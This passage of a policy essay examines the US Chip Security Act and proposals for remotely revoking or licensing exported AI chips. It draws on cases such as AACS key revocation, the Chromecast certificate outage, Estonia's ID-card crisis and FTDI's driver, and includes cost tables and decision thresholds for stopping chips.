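The difference could matter at the second stage. When Commerce assesses stronger mechanisms, it must examine ways to prevent "unauthorized use" of chips, and it may then require any enhancements it considers appropriate. An operating licence is one way to prevent unauthorised use, so a future commerce secretary could argue that the bill allows one. A chip maker would reply that Congress plainly wanted to keep kill switches out. I think the chip maker would have the better argument, but it is odd that the bill leaves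 the question open when one more sentence would settle it.

A company that objected might find it hard to get a court to rule on its objection. The bill adopts a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that exempts export-control decisions from most of the usual rules on administrative procedure and court review. Presidents and Congress have long treated export control as close to foreign policy, where courts tend to defer to the government. The exemption is easier to defend when the government decides who may buy a chip than when it disables one that somebody already owns.

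Commerce already has something close to forward-only revocation. Under its export regulations, it can issue a temporary denial order without first hearing from the company named in it. The order bars the company from receiving US exports for up to 180 days and bars other firms from servicing American equipment the company already has. Because the order restricts the company's suppliers, the chips it already has keep running.

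Congress may soon debate a power to disable chips. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman from Illinois and a cosponsor of the Chip Security Act, told *MIT Technology Review* in November 2026 that he would introduce a stricter bill in the new year. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that the bill would require licences to operate advanced GPUs, verified before a chip could connect. Foster has not published a text.

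### What the smuggling evidence supports

The sponsors justify the bill by pointing to chip smuggling to China. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026), chairman Brian Mast argues that the United States needs confidence that exported chips do not reach the Chinese military. ANI's *US panel advances chip security act to curb smuggling of AI semiconductors* (2026) links the bill to a report in which the House select committee on China concluded that DeepSeek had used advanced Nvidia chips.

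Nobody seriously disputes that smuggling happens, now that Huang has acknowledged it to senators, but its scale is much less certain. CNAS's estimate for 2024 covers too wide a range to show whether the bill would address a small problem or a large one.

The known smuggling methods are also fairly simple. Smugglers have reportedly used front companies, false labels, dummy servers and data centres that they emptied after an inspection. These methods divert intact chips, and no public case involves a smuggler who extracted an AI chip's key. The evidence therefore supports registers, surprise inspections and location checks more strongly than key revocation.

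That could change if the bill works. A smuggler has no reason to spend money extracting a key while nobody checks the chip's location. Compulsory location checks would create a reason, and Commerce would then need a way to deal with leaked keys.

### Industry's objection and Nvidia's private view

The Semiconductor Industry Association, the US chip makers' trade group, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026. It called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

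Foster gives a different account of Nvidia's view. He says the company's representatives told him "yeah, of course we can do this" in technical discussions. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when *MIT Technology Review* asked it to confirm his account. Foster is promoting the bill, so his recollection deserves some caution.

Still, Nvidia's later actions make his account believable. On 30 November it made its Fleet Intelligence monitoring tool compulsory for foreign neoclouds, so monitoring exported chips is very likely feasible. IAPS and others have also described how location checks could work with a firmware change.

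The association has a stronger point about testing. Nobody has run location checks on a million chips whose owners include people trying to cheat, and an extracted key would defeat a check based only on signatures and timing. "We can do this" may therefore be true for honest customers' chips but not for a determined smuggler's. The bill partly allows for this by requiring Commerce to estimate the cost of defeating the stronger mechanisms at scale.

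### Chinese suspicion and Nvidia's denial

In July 2025 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back-door risks in the H20, a less powerful chip designed for the Chinese market. The regulator cited calls in the US Congress for tracking features in exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors and, days later, published a statement headed "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." The company argued that hackers and hostile governments could exploit a built-in way to disable chips.

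Nvidia can oppose kill switches and still monitor chips without contradicting itself, because the Fleet Intelligence program only reads data and cannot change a machine's settings. But Nvidia's denial describes how its chips work today. If Petrie is right that the H100 runs only firmware signed by Nvidia, Nvidia or a government able to compel it could later produce an update that slows or stops the chip. The owner could refuse the update, but would have trouble inspecting it to find out what it did.

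A Chinese buyer's suspicion is therefore reasonable even if everything Nvidia has said is true. A Chinese official also has an obvious interest in making American enforcement look sinister. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reports that Beijing objected again in July 2026, when lawmakers moved to add the three measures to the defence bill.

The same worry could spread to countries the United States wants as customers. A buyer in India or the Gulf might accept a location check but reject a chip that Washington could disable. This is probably why the sponsors disclaim kill switches so firmly. A clear ban on kill switches would reassure those buyers more than the present clause does.

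### How a contract limited AACS LA

AACS LA's power to revoke keys, which the Chip Security Act avoids, comes from contracts. A manufacturer that wants keys for its disc players has to sign a licence agreement accepting that AACS LA may revoke those keys. The film studios that use AACS also have agreements, and can ask for a revocation.

The grounds for revocation are narrow and, in outline, concern what has happened to a key, such as its turning up in more than one device or becoming public. The agreement doesn't let a studio have a player revoked because the studio dislikes the manufacturer. The manufacturer gets notice and can take a dispute to an arbitrator outside AACS LA, who decides whether the grounds exist.

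Manufacturers generally had 90 days' notice to make repairs before a key was revoked. This protected customers, but the WinDVD case showed that it also gave SlySoft time to prepare its next key. An attacker's copy keeps working throughout the notice period, so a long period is better suited to a leak that has already done most of its damage than to a leak that is still spreading.

People who bought the players had not signed the agreement, so they had to rely on the manufacturer to object on their behalf. A large cloud company could negotiate better terms with a chip maker, including direct notice and its own right to arbitration. A university with a few dozen second-hand GPUs would be in much the same position as the owner of a disc player.

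Arbitration also suited AACS because both sides wanted the system to continue. The manufacturer wanted more keys and the studios wanted more players. A smuggler has no contract to lose, and a government accused of breaking a treaty may refuse to accept the arbitrator. For AI chips, contracts could settle disputes between manufacturers and legitimate customers, but other cases would need public law or a treaty.

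### Who would decide

With either an operating licence or a revocation list, someone has to decide which chips to refuse. The candidates for this role differ in what they can find out, how fast they can act and whose interests they serve. The comparison in the table is a judgement based on the earlier cases and on how these institutions usually work.

| Who decides | Speed | Evidence | Appeal | Main danger |
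|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Hours or days | Strong on keys and firmware, weak on who has the chip | Only what the contract provides | Protects its sales, or yields to its home government |
| Export authority | Days to months | Export records, inspections and intelligence | Limited under US export law | Uses chips as leverage in other disputes |
| Court | Days for an emergency order, otherwise months or years | Hears both sides, if the government can disclose its evidence | Built in | Acts too late, or has no power over a foreign owner |
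| Several states jointly | Slow, unless they have agreed rules in advance | Shared inspections, but each side may hide its intelligence | Whatever the treaty provides | Deadlock, or a majority that turns on one member |

The manufacturer is best placed to judge whether a key has leaked, because it knows which chip it gave the key to and can compare a suspicious report with genuine ones. Google and Nvidia already revoke keys without asking a court. But commercial interests may make a manufacturer hesitate to revoke a large customer's chips, or make it too quick to revoke second-hand chips, whose owners would then have to buy new ones.

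Manufacturers know much less about diversion. A front company's chips have valid keys and approved firmware, so the company is more likely to be caught through a false address or an intercepted message. An export authority can collect that kind of evidence and compel companies to answer questions.

The same authority also carries out its government's trade policy, which can change quickly. Faisal reports that Washington still decides case by case whether Nvidia may sell its H200 to China. If Commerce also controlled operating licences, a change of policy could stop chips bought lawfully the year before, without an official having to find that anyone had misused them.

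A court would be the best protection against that, but it might be of little use to a foreign owner. An American judge can give orders to Nvidia or the Commerce Department, but the owner of a stopped chip in Kuala Lumpur would have to hire American lawyers, show a right to sue, and perhaps answer secret evidence. Courts are better suited to reviewing a decision soon after another body makes it than to making every decision themselves.

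### Requiring several signatures

Petrie and Aarne's flexible hardware-enabled guarantees would divide control among several parties. A secure processor beside the AI chip would enforce rules the parties had agreed on, and would accept new rules only if enough of them signed. Rival states could then use the same chips without trusting one another or the manufacturer.

A signature requirement can do the opposite of what its designers want, depending on what the parties have to sign. Suppose five states share the power to renew operating licences.

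| Signatures needed to renew | Who can keep a chip running | Who can stop a chip |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | Any one state | Only all five together |
| 3 of 5 | Any three | Any three |
| 4 of 5 | Any four | Any two |
| 5 of 5 | Only all five together | Any one state |

Requiring more signatures makes it harder to run a chip without permission, but easier to stop one without good reason. If all five have to sign, any one of them can stop every chip by not signing. In general, if a renewal needs *k* signatures from *n* parties, *n* − *k* + 1 refusals block it. Petrie's suggestion of two-thirds of the approved regulators would mean four signatures out of six, so any three could block a renewal.

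When only two rivals can sign renewals, letting either renew alone means each can keep its own chips running whatever the other finds. Requiring both signatures lets each switch off the other's chips by refusing to sign. A treaty between the United States and China would probably need neutral signatories to avoid both problems.

The parties could instead agree to renew every licence automatically unless, say, four of the five had signed an order revoking the chip. The chip could not enforce this rule, because its holder could block a revocation order from reaching it. The states' licensing servers would have to apply the rule, and a state could program its own server to refuse renewals anyway. But if each renewal still needed signatures from three of the five states, three states would have to break the rule together to stop a chip wrongly.

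The type of licence also affects what a majority could do to one member. In the embedded off-switch design with random nonces, the signatories can't tell which chip they are licensing, so they could not single out one state's chips unless that state sent in its requests separately. They also could not single out a smuggled chip. Adding the chip's identity would make it possible to revoke specific chips accurately, but it would also let a majority target one member's chips.

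If Nvidia alone signs the secure processor's firmware, it could replace even a well-chosen rule without asking any of the five states. To prevent this, firmware updates would need joint approval too, which would slow down urgent security fixes. No one has built a prototype of shared control, so we can only guess how long the delays would be.

### Leaks, suspicions and political disputes

A single procedure would serve these cases badly, because the facts in dispute are different.

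Evidence that a key has leaked can be close to conclusive. For example, a buyer may have obtained a forged attestation, or the same identity may have answered from Frankfurt and Singapore within a minute. The manufacturer should be able to put the certificate on hold at once, tell the owner why, and make the revocation permanent after an independent expert has checked the evidence. It should not have the power to stop the chip because of a leaked key, since that would not affect copies of the key.

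The first sign of suspected diversion is usually ambiguous, such as a chip that has stopped responding. The export authority should first ask the owner to present the chip. Avellar and Grunewald's random return requests would give the owner 24 to 48 hours to do so. If the owner couldn't present it, the authority could refuse further licences, and the owner could appeal.

The licence period limits how long that appeal can take. With 14-day licences that chips renew every seven days, a chip stops between seven and 14 days after the authority decides to refuse it. A tribunal would have to rule within seven days to be sure of keeping an innocent owner's chip running. The authority could avoid this deadline by issuing one-day licences until the tribunal ruled. An innocent owner's chip would keep running, and a smuggled one would stop within about a day of the ruling. If the hearing took a month,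 the smuggler would gain about 2% of a chip's four-year working life, which seems acceptable for the sake of a fair hearing.

A political dispute may arise when a government changes its mind about a sale it approved, even though everyone agrees that the chip is intact, its owner is known and it is where the export licence allows it to be. Neither the manufacturer nor an export agency acting alone should have the authority to revoke the chip for that reason. A new policy could apply to future sales and leave earlier buyers' chips running.

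Governments will probably want an exception for war. If so, they should write it into the terms of sale, along with how many states must agree to use it, so that buyers can decide whether to accept the risk, though some would buy elsewhere.

Officials could still try to pass off a political dispute as suspected diversion, since the procedure for diversion would be faster and need fewer signatures. An appeal tribunal could prevent this only if it was independent of the export authority, could see the intelligence behind the suspicion, and could order the authority to renew the licence.

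## What it costs to disable legitimate devices

An appeal can get an innocent owner's chip running again, but it can't recover the work lost in the meantime. No authority has stopped large numbers of AI chips by mistake, so the evidence on the harm from such mistakes comes from cheaper devices.

### Chromecasts with an expired certificate

On 9 March 2025, two models of Google's Chromecast stopped playing video and music sent from phones. Apps told owners that the device was "untrusted" and might have outdated firmware. 9to5Google's *[Fixed] Chromecast (2nd gen) and Audio can’t Cast in ‘Untrusted’ outage* (2025) reported that the fault seemed to affect every second-generation Chromecast and Chromecast Audio, both announced in 2015. Their hardware was fine, and the screensaver still ran. Newer models kept working.

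Google soon said that it had found the cause, but didn't disclose it in its updates. Cluley (2025), in *Chromecast chaos*, linked the failure to an intermediate certificate, which connects a device's own certificate to the root. It expired that day after ten years. If that is right, the devices failed because nobody had replaced the certificate in time, not because anybody had decided to revoke anything.

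Google (2025) announced on its support forum on 13 March that it had begun sending out repaired firmware and would finish over the next few days. On 14 March it said the fix should reach all users that day. People who had reset their Chromecast to factory settings waited longer, because they needed a new version of Google's phone app to set it up again. The new version reached all users on 20 March, 11 days after the failure. Most people try a reset when a gadget stops working, and Google's warning not to do so came a day late. Some owners got a reset device back onto their Wi-Fi by setting their phone's date to before 9 March, but they still couldn't play anything on it.

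Google didn't say how many devices were affected. Android Authority's *Google finally has a successful long-term product, so now it's killing it* (2024) puts sales of all Chromecast generations at more than 100 million, which is at best an upper limit on the number affected. Google apologised but didn't mention compensation in its updates. One owner on the forum had already bought a replacement and wanted a refund.

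The same thing could happen to AI chips under an operating licence. An authority might renew every chip's licence on time and still stop them all by forgetting to renew a certificate higher up the chain.

### Estonia's identity cards

Estonians use the chip in their identity card to sign documents and log in to thousands of public and private services. On 30 August 2017, researchers told Estonia's Information System Authority about a flaw in the cards' Infineon chips. With enough computing power, someone could calculate a card's private key from its public key. According to the authority's *Estonia resolves its ID-card crisis* (2017), the flaw affected about 800,000 cards in a country of 1.3 million people.

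Before blocking the cards' certificates, the government had a software update developed that let people renew them at a police office or from a home computer. The update was possible partly because the cards' firmware contained several cryptographic libraries (Estonian Information System Authority, *Estonia Offers Recommendations in the Light of eID Vulnerability*, 2018). The update was ready on 25 October. A week later the cabinet agreed to block the certificates because officials now judged the threat of identity theft to be real. The police suspended 760,000 of them on 3 November, 65 days after the researchers' warning.

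The cards remained valid as ordinary identity documents. The government reserved the first weekend's renewals for about 35,000 people who needed the card for their work, such as doctors and justice officials (ID.ee, 2017). The health minister warned that hospitals might still face some disruption in the following weeks.

By the end of March 2018, people had renewed 494,000 cards, or 95% of those in electronic use. The government then permanently revoked the certificates of almost 300,000 others. The Estonian Information System Authority's *The majority of electronically used ID-cards were renewed* (2018) reports that most of these had not been used electronically for a year, though about 30,000 had. The Authority knew of no case in which anyone had exploited the flaw.

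ERR News' *ID card crisis cost Information System Authority €1 million* puts the authority's own costs at €1,115,616, or about €1.40 per affected card. That excludes the police's costs and the time people spent renewing. The police demanded €20 million from Gemalto, which made the cards, but later claims were much smaller. ERR News' *PPA seeking €300,000 from Gemalto* describes a €300,000 claim for failing to report the flaw, and ERR News' *PPA say no to ID card compromise, Gemalto still hope for accord* mentions a €1.5 million lawsuit. Privacy International's *ID systems analysed* says that Gemalto eventually had to pay €2.2 million, but links the payment to other faults in the cards. The state paid first, and it is unclear how much it recovered for the Infineon flaw.

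### FTDI's attack on counterfeits

FTDI, a Scottish company, makes the FT232, a chip that connects serial equipment to a computer's USB port. Hackaday's *Watch That Windows Update* (2014) describes it as probably one of the most cloned chips in the world. In 2014 FTDI released a driver, which Microsoft distributed through Windows Update, that set a chip's product number to zero if the chip was counterfeit. Computers use that number to recognise the chip, so the device stopped working on any machine, whether it ran Windows, OS X or Linux (The Register, 2014).

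Many owners did not know that their equipment contained a counterfeit chip, and even sellers could not be sure. SparkFun's *FTDI Drivers and Counterfeit Chips* describes how the company, which sells electronics to hobbyists, began checking its own products as soon as it heard the news.

Hackaday's *FTDI Screws Up, Backs Down* (2014) dates the driver to 26 August. Complaints began in early October, and by 24 October FTDI had withdrawn the driver and Microsoft had rolled it back. This protected chips that had not yet been used with the driver, but it didn't repair those the driver had already disabled, "semi-permanently" in SparkFun's description. Nobody seems to have counted the disabled chips, and their owners had to repair or replace their equipment.

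According to weilawei in *FTDI Removes Driver From Windows Update That Bricked Cloned Chips*, FTDI's chief executive, Fred Dart, promised a replacement driver that would not work with counterfeit chips but would not put users' hardware at risk. This is a much milder penalty than bricking because it leaves the chip unchanged.

Techdirt's *IP Is No Excuse* argued that FTDI should have gone to court rather than disable counterfeit chips with a driver. FTDI had a real grievance, but the counterfeiters had already been paid, so the driver mostly hurt their customers. Disabling smuggled AI chips could likewise hurt someone who bought them resold and knew nothing of their history.

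### What a stopped GPU costs

Suppose a data-centre GPU rents for $3 an hour. Actual rents vary with the GPU model and the market, and the losses below rise or fall in proportion.

| Chips stopped | 1 day | 5 days | 15 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $72 | $360 | $1,080 |
| 1,000 | $72,000 | $360,000 | $1.08 million |
| 100,000 | $7.2 million | $36 million | $108 million |

Most Chromecast owners waited about five days for a fix, and Play Integrity's longest recent incident lasted 15 days. The owner of an idle chip saves perhaps $2 a day in electricity.

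If the chip never works again, the owner loses roughly the price of a new one (assumed earlier to be $30,000), plus rent until the replacement arrives. The owner loses much less if the chip still works but is no longer trusted. If customers who don't need attestation would rent it for 10% less, the loss would be about $7 a day.

### How one missing chip can stop thousands

These figures treat each chip as if it worked alone. In a large training job, thousands of chips each process part of the data, then combine their results before starting the next step. If one chip stops, the others wait until the operator removes or replaces it and restarts the job from the last checkpoint, a saved copy of the model's progress.

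If a job runs on 10,000 chips that each rent for $3 an hour, halting it wastes $30,000 an hour. If the operator had no replacement and could not rearrange the job to run without the lost chip, losing one chip for a day would cost $720,000, or 10,000 times that chip's rent.

Spare chips remove most of that loss. Suppose the operator saves a checkpoint every 30 minutes and needs 15 minutes to switch to a spare. On average, the job loses 15 minutes of completed work and waits another 15 minutes, which together cost $15,000. After that, the only remaining loss is one spare chip. Some jobs can also drop a group of chips and continue without it. If the job runs on 100 groups of 100 chips, dropping one group costs about $300 an hour.

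Operators need spares anyway because GPUs break. At the replacement rate of 0.45% a year that Avellar and Grunewald cite, a cluster of 10,000 GPUs would lose one about every eight days. Losing one more to a revocation would be a familiar nuisance.

Timing matters more when an authority revokes several chips in the same cluster. If 50 chips stopped at different times, the operator might have to restart 50 times, at a total cost of $750,000. If all 50 stopped together and there were enough spares, the operator would need only one restart. With an hour's notice, the operator could also save a checkpoint just before the chips stopped and lose only the 15 minutes needed for the switch.

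Spare chips don't help if they fail for the same reason as the chips they replace. Spares bought in the same order may share a revoked batch key, and a failure of the licensing service would stop them too.

### When to revoke

Let *p* be the probability that a chip is compromised, *H* the harm that revoking it would prevent, and *C* the cost of stranding it if it is innocent. Whoever makes the decision should revoke when

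*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *C*

which is the same as requiring *p* to be greater than *C*/(*C* + *H*). The table shows how certain the authority would need to be. The last column adds the $720,000 lost when a 10,000-chip job stops for a day to the $30,000 price of the chip.

| Harm that revocation would prevent | Certainty needed if the chip works alone | Certainty needed if it halts a large job for a day |
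|---|---|---|
| $30,000 | 50% | 96% |
| $300,000 | 9% | 71% |
| $3 million | 1% | 20% |

*H* is the hardest number to estimate and is easy to exaggerate. It covers only the harm that revocation would prevent. If a smuggler has disabled the licence lock, refusing a licence prevents nothing, so *H* is zero and even certainty that the chip was smuggled would not justify refusing. If an attacker can extract another key within a week, revoking the current one prevents at most a week's harm.

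For a diverted chip, one starting point is the value of the computing it would otherwise do, about $26,000 a year at a rent of $3 an hour. An official who thought this computing would do damage worth ten times its rent in a forbidden country would use $260,000, though people will disagree about that multiple far more than about the rent.

The formula also treats the loss of a compromised chip as negligible. That is reasonable for a smuggler's chip. But when a thief has copied the key of an honest company's chip, the company loses its chip even though the suspicion was correct. The full cost *C* then applies whatever the value of *p*, and the test becomes *p* × *H* > *C*.

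### One key for 10,000 chips

Suppose that 10,000 chips share a key, and the authority is certain that one of them leaked it but doesn't know which. Revoking the key would prevent harm from the leaked copy, but it would also disable the 9,999 chips that didn't leak it. If their owners had to replace them at $30,000 each, the cost would be about $300 million. Revocation would be justified only if it prevented more harm than that. If the authority were only 50% sure of the leak, the potential harm would have to exceed $600 million.

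A leaked shared key may do more harm than a leaked individual key, because a thief can hide forged reports among those from thousands of legitimate machines, but it is unlikely to do 10,000 times more. If each chip had its own key, revoking the leaked key would disable only one chip.

Disabling legitimate chips costs much less if their owners can get new keys. Stopping 10,000 chips for five days would cost $3.6 million in lost rent, about one-eightieth of the cost of replacing them. If the chips kept computing and lost only their trusted status, the cost might be $72,000 a day. Android's batch keys are tolerable partly because a phone that fails attestation still works as a phone.

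Someone who wanted to sabotage a chip maker or its customers could also extract one batch key and publish it. The authority would then have to either revoke the key at great expense or leave a publicly known key in use.

### Steps short of revocation

The authority usually has cheaper options than revoking a chip permanently. The table covers a single suspected chip, assumed to rent for $3 an hour and to need an operating licence.

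| Step | Loss to an innocent owner | What a guilty holder keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Almost nothing | Full use of the chip, and a tip-off |
| One day's grace before stopping it | Little, if there is a spare | One more day's use |
| Half speed for a week | $252 | Half the chip's output |
| Hold for a week | $504 | Nothing during the hold, if the lock works |
| New key after inspection | The wait and any inspection fee | Nothing from the old key, if the maker has fixed the flaw |

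A warning is most useful when the owner is honest and doesn't know about the problem, for example because an employee has copied a key. The warning has to reach a person and tell them what to do. In early 2016 another FTDI driver responded to counterfeit chips by sending a warning as data to the attached equipment. Users generally would not have seen it, and critics feared that industrial machinery might react to it. The Chromecast message did reach people, but it suggested that outdated firmware was the cause and didn't tell them to leave the device alone.

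Slowing a chip instead of disabling it works badly in a large training job, because the other chips have to wait for it. Halving one chip's speed could halve the speed of the whole job, so an operator would probably remove the chip. Slowing makes more sense for a chip that serves customers on its own.

A hold is often the best response to a doubtful case. Suppose the probability of compromise is 10%, revocation would prevent $100,000 of harm, and a replacement costs $30,000. Revoking at once has an expected benefit of $10,000 and an expected cost of $27,000, so it isn't worthwhile. A three-day hold would cost an innocent owner $216 in rent. If a $2,000 inspection during the hold showed whether the chip was compromised, the authority could get nearly all of the benefit for about $2,200.

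Holds do even less harm to legitimate owners when they apply to chips that have stopped responding to location checks. Most of these chips will probably be broken, so their owners lose nothing when a licence is refused. A legitimate owner whose chip still works will complain and can then show it to an inspector, while a smuggler has more reason to keep quiet.

Estonia combined several of these steps. The government allowed time for a repair, suspended the certificates, served essential workers first, and waited almost five months before revoking the remaining certificates. The Estonian Information System Authority notes that other countries revoked their affected certificates, whereas Estonia could suspend its own. But Estonia's success depended on the cards being able to use different cryptography. The identity key in an H100's fuses can't be replaced, so a chip maker that wanted the same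 option would have to build in a second key, or a way to create one, before selling the chip.

### Paying for mistakes

An authority that doesn't compensate owners will tend to revoke chips too readily, because it sees the harm from a compromised chip but doesn't bear the loss when it disables a legitimate one. If it had to pay owners for its mistakes, it would weigh that loss against the harm.

Compensating owners for isolated mistakes would be cheap. If an authority wrongly stopped one chip in 1,000 each year for a week, reimbursing the lost rent would cost about 50 cents a year per chip in the system. Compensation for halted training jobs would add more, though the authority could reasonably expect operators to keep spare chips. To stop smugglers from claiming, the authority could require owners to present the chip before being paid.

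A fund of that size could not cover a general failure. Stopping a million chips for 15 days would cost about $1.1 billion in rent alone. The authority, the manufacturer or an insurer would have to accept that liability in advance. Estonia's dispute with Gemalto suggests that owners might not recover the money from a supplier afterwards.

### Buyers who go elsewhere

The possibility of a shutdown may also reduce a chip maker's sales, even if no shutdown ever happens. A buyer planning a data centre might prefer a slightly slower chip that no foreign government can shut down. For a company that sells a million chips at $30,000 each, losing 1% of those sales would reduce revenue by $300 million, as much as the cost of replacing the batch of 10,000.

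There is little direct evidence of how many buyers would leave. Owners were furious with FTDI, but nobody seems to have shown how that affected its sales. China's questioning of Nvidia over alleged back doors shows that a government may become suspicious even of proposed tracking. We can't tell from this case what Chinese companies would have bought otherwise, because Beijing also wants them to use domestic chips. Buyers can also leave only if they have another supplier. A company that wants the fastest chips may not have one, and if Washington imposed the same rule on every American chipmaker, switching between them wouldn't avoid it.

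Supporters of tracking reply that it could increase sales, because officials may approve exports to customers they would otherwise consider too risky. A server supplier with Malaysian customers had this in mind when it told Martin that it would gladly adopt Nvidia's monitoring tool. One supplier's stated willingness is also weak evidence, but the reasoning is sound wherever the alternative is no sale.

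That argument supports tracking more than remote shutdown. Location checks and inspections can reassure an export official without giving anyone the power to stop a customer's work. A maker that did include remote shutdown would probably keep more of its nervous customers if the contract limited the grounds for using it and promised to compensate them for mistaken shutdowns.
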